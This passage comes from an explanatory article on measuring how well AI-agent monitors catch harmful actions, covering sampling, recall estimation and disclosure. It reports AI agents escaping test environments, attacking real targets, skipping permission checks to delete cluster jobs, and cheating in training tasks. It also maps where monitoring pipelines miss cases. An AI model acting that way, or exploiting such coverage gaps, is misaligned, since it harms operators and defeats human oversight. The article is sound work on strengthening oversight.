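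Some harmful calls do far more damage than that, so a team could skip the second stage for a few actions, such as deleting a live database. Skipping it for every action would block too many harmless calls. In a harmless session where 200 calls reached the classifier, the first stage alone would produce about 17 false denials on average, compared with fewer than one with both stages. Seventeen is close to the limit of 20 denials at which auto mode stops and asks a person.

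### A search that missed an incident through its coverage

A two-stage monitor can also search old transcripts, where results aren't needed immediately. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search that began on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By the next day it had found the three incidents, spread over six runs, that it later replayed through its monitors.

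Anthropic initially missed a fourth incident because it had used an agentic search to find the relevant transcripts quickly, and the search overlooked a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found this set in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. It included a January run in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked a real target.

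This was a failure of coverage, which is the share of harmful items that a monitor examines. Overall recall is coverage multiplied by recall on the examined items. The first search covered six of the seven harmful runs now known, so even a perfect review of all 141,006 runs could have found only 86% of them and three of the four incidents.

A gap like this can go unnoticed when many runs were reviewed, because the total doesn't show what the search left out. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the office of US Representative Casar asked which time period, models and types of evaluation the 141,006 runs covered, and whether Anthropic could affirm that the three incidents were the only ones.

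### Narrowing 481 million transcripts

The fourth incident led Anthropic to run the search mentioned earlier, which covered 481 million transcripts, including evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, training environments and subagent logs. The first stage looked for public IP addresses (the numbers that identify computers on the internet), web addresses and similar signs of internet access, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude then reviewed these and found no cases of similar or worse severity beyond the four already known.

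The first stage flagged 1.9% of the transcripts for Claude to read. Counting each of the seven runs as one transcript, the known severe cases made up about 1 in 69 million of all transcripts and about 1 in 1.3 million of the flagged ones, which is the first stage's precision for severe incidents. One full-time reviewer spending five minutes on each flagged transcript would need more than 380 years to read them all. The first stage was still very useful as a filter because it cut the number of transcripts Claude had to read about 52-fold.

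Claude still had to do most of the narrowing. To leave people with 100 transcripts to read, it would have to dismiss all but 1 in 92,000. A second stage that wrongly flagged 0.4% of the transcripts it received would leave nearly 37,000. An error rate far below 0.4% is more plausible here than in auto mode, because breaking into a company's systems is easier to recognise than going slightly beyond a user's request. The search was also limited to cases about as severe as the known ones, so Claude could dismiss minor misbehaviour.

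The result is fairly good evidence that the transcripts contain no other severe incident of this kind. Web addresses are a broad sign of internet access, so the first stage probably missed little of it. The search also found the known incidents again, but this is weaker evidence because Anthropic already knew what they looked like when it designed the search. The first stage only selected transcripts with signs of internet access, so Claude would never have reviewed the transcript of an agent that destroyed files on an isolated computer.

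### What sampling does to recall

Anthropic also monitors its own staff's use of its models, but much of this monitoring covers only a sample. An appendix to its August *Risk Report* (2026) describes the pipeline, and a blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report: Reading It For The Cybers* (2026), lists the sampling rates.

| Traffic | What the monitor reads | Share checked |
|---|---|---|
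| Outputs with extended reasoning from common agent programs | The output | All |
| Outputs with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | The output | 5% |
| Tool calls with real effects from common coding agents | The output and the prompt before it | 25% |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | The output and the prompt before it | 0.2% |
| All other traffic | The output and the prompt before it | 0.02%, inconsistently |

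Anthropic adds in an April risk update that the monitor with access to the prompt also reads everything the output-only monitor flags. Further filters then remove common false positives, and a summarising tool picks out the most concerning actions. About 50 trajectories a week reach researchers, who read them and decide which to escalate.

Random sampling saves as much computing as a filter that passes the same number of calls, but it doesn't raise the proportion of harmful calls. A 25% sample contains a quarter of both the harmful and the harmless calls, so its likelihood ratio is 1. If the imaginary company ran its two-stage monitor on a random quarter of its calls, it would have about 4 true alarms a day instead of 16, and 25 false ones instead of 100. Precision would stay at 14%, but recall would fall from 81% to 20%.

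Sampling reduces the chance of detection less when an agent misbehaves repeatedly. The next table is for a hypothetical monitor that catches 90% of the harmful calls it reads, judges each call separately and makes independent errors.

| Share of calls checked | Chance of catching a session with one harmful call | With ten harmful calls |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | nearly 100% |
| 25% | 23% | 92% |
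| 5% | 4.5% | 37% |
| 0.2% | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.2% |

The table is too pessimistic for a monitor that reads the prompt, because a later prompt usually contains the agent's earlier actions. If an agent does something harmful and then makes 20 more calls, a 25% sample has a 99.7% chance of including at least one of those calls, compared with 4% for a 0.2% sample. The monitor can then detect the earlier action, although Anthropic's tests found that monitors can miss more in very long transcripts. This overlap between prompts is why Anthropic can say that the monitor covers most prompts from common agent programs despite the 25% rate.

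Some activity wasn't monitored at all. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes how an employee whose AI use wasn't logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started subagents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. People found out from the damage. Anthropic believes the subagent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this because there is no record.

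Evaluations were another gap. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. By the end of August, Anthropic had extended offline monitoring to most other internal uses of agents and added a classifier that stops a test when a model tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access. The sampling rates in the table predate that expansion.

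### How later stages discard true cases

Every stage that removes false alarms can also remove true ones. In the pipeline that Anthropic described in April, the second stage discarded 95% of what the prompt-reading monitor flagged. Staff tested the pipeline by adding five transcripts from an internal exercise, in which people had simulated misbehaviour, to a day of ordinary traffic. The pipeline surfaced four of the five. On its own, the monitor's original version flagged four of the same transcripts, and its newer version flagged all five. The pipeline could therefore have lost the missing transcript at either stage, depending on which version was running.

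In two real incidents, Claude Mythos Preview inadvertently deleted large numbers of jobs on a cluster. The first stage flagged both cases, but neither reached a researcher. Anthropic thinks this is probably because the second stage concentrates on routes to much more serious harm. Anthropic would still have liked to see these cases, because they clearly violated what the user wanted. Excellent recall for careless deletions in the first stage doesn't help if the second stage dismisses alarms because the behavior was careless.

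Changes to the later filters can reduce recall without anyone noticing. Anthropic acknowledged that it regularly updated the second stage's filters without measuring the effect on recall. As with exceptions to rules, a team has to retest after each update, here by running known harmful transcripts through the whole pipeline and recording where any are filtered out.

A fixed review capacity causes a similar loss as traffic grows. Suppose a pipeline checks a million exchanges a week, its first stage flags 1% of them, and its second stage discards 95% of those. That leaves 500 exchanges, of which researchers can read 50. If traffic doubles, 1,000 exchanges remain, but researchers can still read only 50. A true case that ranked fortieth before could now rank eightieth, and nobody would read it even though both stages had flagged it.

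Human review is the final stage, and reviewers can also dismiss true cases. Anthropic uses automated monitors to find faulty training environments, such as tasks that a model can solve only by cheating. Anthropic found that in some cases human reviewers dismissed correct flags as false positives, and the faulty environments stayed in training longer than they should have. The company is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

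## Measuring precision on live traffic

To find out what share of a running monitor's alarms are true, a team has to read a sample of them and work out how far off the result could be by chance. A benchmark isn't a substitute, because its mix of harmful and harmless actions differs from the team's own traffic. Measuring how many harmful actions the monitor misses is harder, because they are among millions of actions it didn't flag.

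### Why a benchmark's precision doesn't carry over

In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) measured how the share of malicious apps in a test set affects the scores of Android malware detectors. They took 10% as a realistic share, based on several industry and research estimates. They trained a detector called MaMaDroid on apps from 2014, 90% of them malicious, and tested it on apps from the next two years, 10% of them malicious. Then they removed harmless apps from the test set until 90% of those left were malicious. Recall stayed the same because the malicious apps were the same, but precision rose because there were fewer harmless apps to flag by mistake. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.30 to 0.96.

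Testing a detector on apps from the same period as its training apps also inflates results. Another detector, Drebin, scored 0.91 when its training and test apps came from the same three years, but 0.58 when every test app was newer than the apps it had trained on. Both tests had 10% malicious apps, so the share of malicious apps can't explain the difference.

A team can correct a published precision for the mix. If p is the precision in the test, b₀ the share of harmful items in the test and b₁ the share in live traffic, Bayes' rule gives:

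odds that a live alarm is true = p / (1 − p) × (1 − b₀) / b₀ × b₁ / (1 − b₁)

The first two factors recover the likelihood ratio, and the third applies it to the new base rate. This assumes that recall and the false positive rate are the same in live traffic as in the test.

An experiment with Drebin shows how that assumption can fail. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) combined 10,000 harmless apps from Google's app store with 1,000 malicious ones from Chinese stores. Drebin's precision was 96.8%. When the malicious apps also came from Google's store, precision fell to 93.0% and recall fell from 96% to 85%. One of the five strongest signs of a harmless app was the web address of Google's store, so Drebin was partly detecting which store an app came from.

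With ten harmless apps for every malicious one, the two precision figures imply likelihood ratios of about 300 and 130. If 1 app in 1,000 were malicious, the first ratio would give a precision of 23% and the second 12%, so even after correcting for the base rate, one estimate is about twice the other.

Arp and colleagues also reviewed 30 papers on machine learning from leading security conferences. Only 10% clearly committed the base-rate fallacy, but 90% used data that was at least partly unrepresentative, and more than half evaluated their systems only in the laboratory. Correcting for the base rate therefore often leaves the larger problem of unrepresentative data in place, so a team has to measure its monitor's precision on its own traffic.

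### Sampling alarms rule by rule

Suppose a company's agents make about 2 million tool calls in a month, and three rules raise 20,000 alarms. The team can't read them all, so it estimates precision as follows.

1. It fixes the unit and the definition of harm in writing. Here the unit is one tool call, and a call is harmful if it changes, deletes or discloses something the user hadn't authorised.
2. It groups the month's alarms by rule. If several rules flagged the same call, that call goes into only one group.
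3. It draws a random sample from each large group and reads every alarm in a small one.
4. Two people label each alarm without seeing each other's answers or the monitor's explanation, and a third settles disagreements.
5. It multiplies the share of true alarms in each sample by the size of the group and adds up the results.

| Rule | Alarms | Read | True among those read | Estimated true alarms | 95% interval |
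|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18,000 | 200 | 1 | 90 | 2 to 500 |
| B | 1,900 | 200 | 10 | 95 | 46 to 171 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 30 | 30 | None needed |
| All | 20,000 | 500 | 41 | 215 | about 115 to 630 |

Precision is 215 out of 20,000, or about 1.1%. Without the weighting, the team would have divided 41 by 500 and reported 8.2%, more than seven times the weighted figure. The unweighted figure is too high because the team read every alarm from the best rule but only 1 in 90 from the worst.

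A 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true value in about 95 of every 100 repeated samples. The intervals for rules A and B in the table are exact binomial intervals. To combine them, the team squares the distance from each rule's estimate to its upper limit, adds the squares and takes the square root, then does the same for the lower limits. Precision could therefore be anywhere from 0.6% to 3.1%.

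Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from rule A, where one true alarm in the sample represents 90 in the month. If the team reads more alarms, they should be rule A's. Reading another 400 and finding true ones at the same rate would lower the upper limit on that rule's true alarms for the month from about 500 to about 260.

These intervals are too narrow if alarms come in groups. When a build script sets off the same rule fifty times, reading ten of those alarms gives little more information than reading one. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers, handles a similar problem, since many of its data points come from the same paper. It resamples whole papers at random 10,000 times, recalculates the result each time, and takes the interval from the spread of those results. A team monitoring agents can do the same with whole sessions.

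### Getting two people to agree

Arp and colleagues' review is a good model for labelling. Two people assessed each paper independently, then discussed it with a third who could settle disputes. The reviewers changed their criteria twice as they learned more, and both times they reassessed the papers they had already finished. Before they settled disputes, their agreement was 0.83 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure that corrects for agreement by chance. They treat values above 0.8 as reliable.

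When harm is rare, the percentage of alarms on which two reviewers agree doesn't show whether their labels are reliable. Two reviewers who labeled every one of rule A's alarms false without reading them would agree 100% of the time. It is more informative to report how many alarms at least one reviewer labeled true, and how many of those both labeled true.

Some alarms will stay unclear, perhaps because nobody can establish what the user had authorised. Arp and colleagues warn against dropping such cases from a test, since the remaining cases are then easier than real traffic. Pendlebury and colleagues had left out apps that only one to three antivirus programs had flagged, about 13% of the collection they drew from, because either label could have been unfair to some detectors. A team can keep the unclear alarms by calculating precision twice, counting them first as true and then as false.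 If rule B's 200 alarms included 10 unclear ones as well as the 10 true ones, its precision would be between 5% and 10%, before allowing for chance.

### Why recall is harder to measure

To estimate recall, the team also needs to know how many of the 2 million unflagged calls were harmful. Suppose it reads 3,000 of them at random and finds nothing harmful. If a share q of the unflagged calls were harmful, the chance of finding none would be (1 − q)³⁰⁰⁰. That chance drops to 5% when q is about 0.1%, so 0.1% is the approximate 95% upper limit on the harmful share. The rule of three gives a quick approximation of this limit, which is 3 / n when all n sampled calls are harmless.

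A rate of 0.1% among 2 million calls means 2,000 misses. With 215 true alarms, recall could be anywhere from about 10% (215 out of 2,215) to 100%, even after the team has spent 250 hours reviewing calls at five minutes each.

To show that the rules catch at least half of the harmful calls, it would have to read about 28,000 unflagged calls and find none harmful. To show that they catch 90%, it would have to read about 250,000, which would take more than 20,000 hours.

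The largest AI companies have the same problem on a larger scale. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) compile figures Anthropic has published on monitoring its internal agents. Its monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million. If Anthropic read 3,000 random unflagged transcripts from one week and found no harm, the rest of that week's unflagged transcripts could still include 50,000 to 100,000 harmful ones.

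People at Anthropic read about 50 flagged transcripts each week, but these have already passed its later filters, so they can't be used to estimate the precision of all 100,000 flags. A random sample of 50 from all the flags would give an unbiased but rough estimate. If none of the 50 were true, the 95% upper bound from the rule of three would still be 6,000 true flags.

### Estimating what the monitor misses

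**Risk-weighted sampling** reads a larger share of the calls where misses are likely. Suppose a model selects the 20,000 riskiest of the 2 million unflagged calls. The team reads 1,500 of those and 1,500 of the rest, and finds 6 harmful calls in the first sample and none in the second. Each call in the first sample represents about 13 risky calls, so the team estimates 80 misses and a recall of 73%.

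The estimate is unbiased as long as every unflagged call had a known chance of selection above zero. But by the rule of three, there could still be nearly 4,000 misses among the other 1.98 million calls, more than before, because the team read fewer of them. To rely on the 73%, the team has to assume that the model put nearly all the misses in the risky group. Even without that assumption, the method is useful because it finds misses that engineers can use to write new rules.

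**The overlap between two monitors** gives another estimate of the rules' recall. The team runs a second monitor on all the traffic, confirms which of its alarms are true, and counts how many of those the rules also flagged. If the second monitor finds 40 harmful calls and the rules flagged 24 of them, the rules' estimated recall is 60%, with an interval of 43% to 75%. Ecologists estimate fish populations in the same way, by marking some fish and counting how many in the next catch are marked.

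This works only if the second monitor is no more likely to find the calls that the rules catch than the ones they miss. Suppose there are 1,000 harmful calls, of which 200 are obvious, and each monitor independently catches 90% of the obvious calls and 5% of the others. The rules catch 220 calls, a recall of 22%. The second monitor also catches 220, including about 164 that the rules catch, so the team would estimate the rules' recall at 75%. IT Brief UK reports a complete overlap between OpenAI's monitor and its employees' reports, which by the same method would imply perfect recall.

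**Planted test cases** let a team estimate recall without searching for real harm. The team inserts calls it knows to be harmful into ordinary traffic and counts how many set off an alarm. If the rules flag 40 of 50, recall on those cases is 80%, with an interval of 66% to 90%. A handful of cases is too few for a precise estimate. When Anthropic's pipeline surfaced four of the five transcripts that staff had planted, the result was compatible with any recall from 28% to 99%.

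The planted cases have to resemble real harm, which nobody can check for kinds of harm that haven't been seen yet. They also have to enter at the same point as real traffic, or the test will miss gaps in coverage. Pistillo and colleagues point out that American clinical laboratories must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside patients' samples. They add that such tests probably overstate detection, because people and models behave differently when they suspect a test.

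A team can also collect real cases over time, as Anthropic did for Claude Code's auto mode. The classifier allowed 9 of 52 real overeager actions, a miss rate of 17% with a 95% interval of about 9% to 30%. Anthropic took these cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore leaves out actions that nobody noticed, and the interval doesn't account for this gap.

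### How small labelling errors swamp a rare event

The calculations so far assume that the labels are right. Suppose reviewers of the 3,000 unflagged calls wrongly label 0.5% of harmless calls as harmful, which would be a very low error rate for such ambiguous material. They would report 15 misses where there were none. Scaled up to 2 million calls, those errors would add 10,000 to the estimated number of misses, and recall would appear to be 2%.

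Precision has the same weakness. At the same error rate, reviewers reading 200 false alarms from rule A would mislabel one as true on average, and one true alarm is what the team found. All 90 of rule A's estimated true alarms could therefore come from one labelling mistake. The easiest protection is to have a third person recheck every case that anyone labelled harmful. There are few such cases, and an error in any of them is multiplied by a large number.

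The opposite shortcut is to assume that all live traffic is harmless and count every alarm as false. This requires no labels, but it counts true alarms as mistakes. The error is negligible for a noisy monitor. The earlier company's original rules raised 18 true alarms and 5,000 false ones a day, so the measured false positive rate would be only 0.4% too high in relative terms. For a monitor that raised 18 true alarms and 18 false ones, the measured rate would be double the real one. The relative error is therefore largest for the most precise monitors. The shortcut also can't measure precision, because it assumes that no alarm is true.

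### Correcting for a model's mistakes

Since people can read so few items, teams often have a language model do the labelling and then correct for its errors. The usual correction is the formula given earlier for the true base rate, (share flagged − f) / (r − f), called the Rogan–Gladen estimator after the researchers who published it in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it from the fact that a judge's flags are a mixture of correct detections and false alarms. Subtracting f removes the false alarms, and dividing by r − f makes up for the misses.

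In practice, r and f are estimates. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, the judge model correctly flagged 61 of 70 positive pairs and correctly rejected 91 of 94 negative ones, so r is 87% and f is 3.2%. If such a judge flagged 5% of a large set, the corrected figure would be 2.1%. But with 3 errors in 94, f could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7% to 9%, which would put the corrected figure anywhere from 5% to zero. The study sets the corrected figure to zero whenever the judge flags less than 3.2%. This kind of correction doesn't help measure harm that occurs once in 10,000 calls unless the team has tested the judge on tens of thousands of harmless calls.

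*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives an interval for the corrected figure and a way to divide the human labelling between positive and negative examples that shortens the interval. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the judge flags harmful items only slightly more often than harmless ones, so that r − f is small. If a judge flags 20% of harmful items and 15% of harmless ones, the formula divides by 0.05, so an error of one percentage point in the share flagged becomes an error of 20 points in the result.

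The correction fails completely if the judge flags nothing. In one batch from *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that handle customers' transactions, the judge raised no flags although people confirmed 23 defects, and the formula gave a defect rate of zero or below. The study also measured the judge's recall, about 20%, as the share of defect patterns it recognised, but the formula needed recall over individual conversation turns. The paper therefore presents its corrected rates, three to six times the uncorrected ones, as rough orders of magnitude.

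Prediction-powered inference takes a different approach. The model labels everything, people label a random sample of the same items, and the difference between the two on that sample corrects the model's overall result. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the formula, which in words is:

estimate = people's share on the sample + λ × (model's share on the remaining items − model's share on the sample)

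The number λ sets how much weight the model gets. For any fixed λ, the estimate is unbiased even if the model is biased, provided the sample is random and people's labels are correct.

Suppose people read 400 of rule A's 18,000 alarms and find 4 true, or 1%. The model labels 16 of those 400 as true, or 4%, including all 4 that people confirmed. It labels 3.6% of the other 17,600 as true.

| Method | Estimated share of true alarms | True alarms |
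|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 3.6% | about 650 |
| People alone | 1.0% | 180 |
| Combined, λ = 1 | 0.6% | about 110 |
| Combined, λ = 0.25 | 0.9% | about 160 |

Giving the model full weight is worse here than ignoring it, because its 12 false verdicts in the sample add enough noise to roughly triple the variance of an estimate based on people's labels alone. The best weight for this model is about 0.25, which reduces the variance to roughly a quarter below that of the labels alone, about the same reduction as having people read another 130 alarms. A model that agreed with people more closely would reduce the variance further.

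The original paper, *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), applied the method to several real tasks. In all of them, the interval calculated from uncorrected model labels failed to contain the true value. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for how many human labels a team needs. These reduce to the ordinary sample-size formulas when the model's labels are uninformative.

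The Rogan–Gladen correction can reuse error rates measured earlier, but it assumes the judge's error rates are the same on the new traffic. Prediction-powered inference doesn't assume this, but it needs fresh human labels from that traffic. It also can't solve the recall problem by itself. If people read 3,000 unflagged calls and find none harmful, they learn nothing about which harmful calls the model misses.

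### What companies should disclose

People outside a company can't sample its alarms, so they depend on what it reports. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, published in 2026 by a research organisation that studies how to govern AI, examines what Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed about reviewing their own agents' transcripts. It concludes that outsiders can't judge from this how well the monitoring works. Anthropic had reported how often its monitors flagged synthetic attacks, but not how many of those attacks got past the later filters and reached a person. GovAI recommends that companies:

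1. report what fraction of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment;
2. report what fraction of synthetic attack transcripts the pipeline sends to human review;
3. report what fraction of those the reviewers escalate;
4. report the time between an attack and its detection;
5. make synthetic attacks similar to the attacks they might really face.

Multiplying the first three fractions gives an estimate of recall for the whole system. If a company monitors 95% of outputs, its pipeline passes on 80% of the attacks in them and reviewers escalate 90% of those, the company catches about 68% of all attacks. This assumes that attacks are as common in the monitored traffic as in the rest, which may be far from true.

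*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a gap in OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI had reported that less than 0.1% of its traffic went unmonitored. But when its models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, they were running cybersecurity evaluations that the relevant monitors didn't cover. About 10% of the agents' activity was also missing from the transcripts. A coverage figure should therefore be broken down by how much damage an agent could do in each setting.

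The time to detection doesn't include how long a company then takes to respond. Pistillo and colleagues cite another OpenAI incident, in which the monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. They propose measuring the whole delay by adding the times from the agent's action to the flag, from the flag to the review, and from the review to the remedy.

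None of GovAI's five recommendations covers false alarms. A company that sent every transcript to human review would score 100% on the second recommendation but overwhelm its reviewers. Charnock and colleagues partly fill this gap by proposing that independent evaluators work inside AI companies with access like an employee's. Among other tasks, the evaluators would read a sample of flagged transcripts to check how often the flags are false. Such findings go out of date quickly because companies keep changing their monitors, so they recommend continuous assessment with a public report at least every quarter.

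### A minimum report

A company that uses agents can report on its own monitor in less than a page. The next table is such a report for the three rules, assuming the agents made 2.2 million calls and the monitor covered 2.02 million of them.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Period and versions | One month, with the versions of the rules and of the agent's model |
| Unit and definition | One tool call that changes, deletes or discloses something the user hadn't authorised |
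| Coverage | 2.02 million of 2.2 million calls (92%); calls by subagents not monitored |
| Counts | 20,000 alarms, 500 read, 41 true |
| Sampling and labelling | Random within each rule (200, 200 and all 100); two blind labellers and a third for disputes |
| Precision | 1.1%, interval 0.6% to 3.1% |
| Recall on planted cases | 40 of 50, interval 66% to 90% |
| Recall on live traffic | Not established; no harm in 3,000 unflagged calls, which allows up to 2,000 misses |
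| Next measurement | In a month, or sooner if the model, the rules or the agents' tools change |

Precision should be reported alongside coverage, because a monitor that isn't running raises no false alarms. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's classifiers didn't run on traffic from its human feedback platforms until April 2026. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging. Anyone who sampled Anthropic's alarms during that time could have calculated their precision correctly without learning that the classifiers had skipped about 133 million exchanges.

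The team should calculate precision separately for each month. If a monitor raises 1,000 alarms a month and 20% of them are true for eleven months but only 2% in the twelfth, precision for the whole year is still 18.5%. Pendlebury and colleagues prefer separate monthly results for this reason. They found that Drebin did better than a deep-learning detector for the first few months after training but worse over two years, so a team that compared them only in the first month would have chosen the wrong one for long-term use. The team still needs to measure again after retraining, because the extended version of the study, *TESSERACT* (2024), found that even retrained detectors may not perform consistently over time.

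At five minutes an alarm, two people who each read 500 alarms need about 83 hours in total. A team that doesn't have that much time every month could do the full measurement once a quarter and read 50 random alarms from each large rule in the months between. Fifty alarms are too few to measure a precision of 0.5%, but they would probably be enough to show that a rule's precision had fallen from 30% to 5%.
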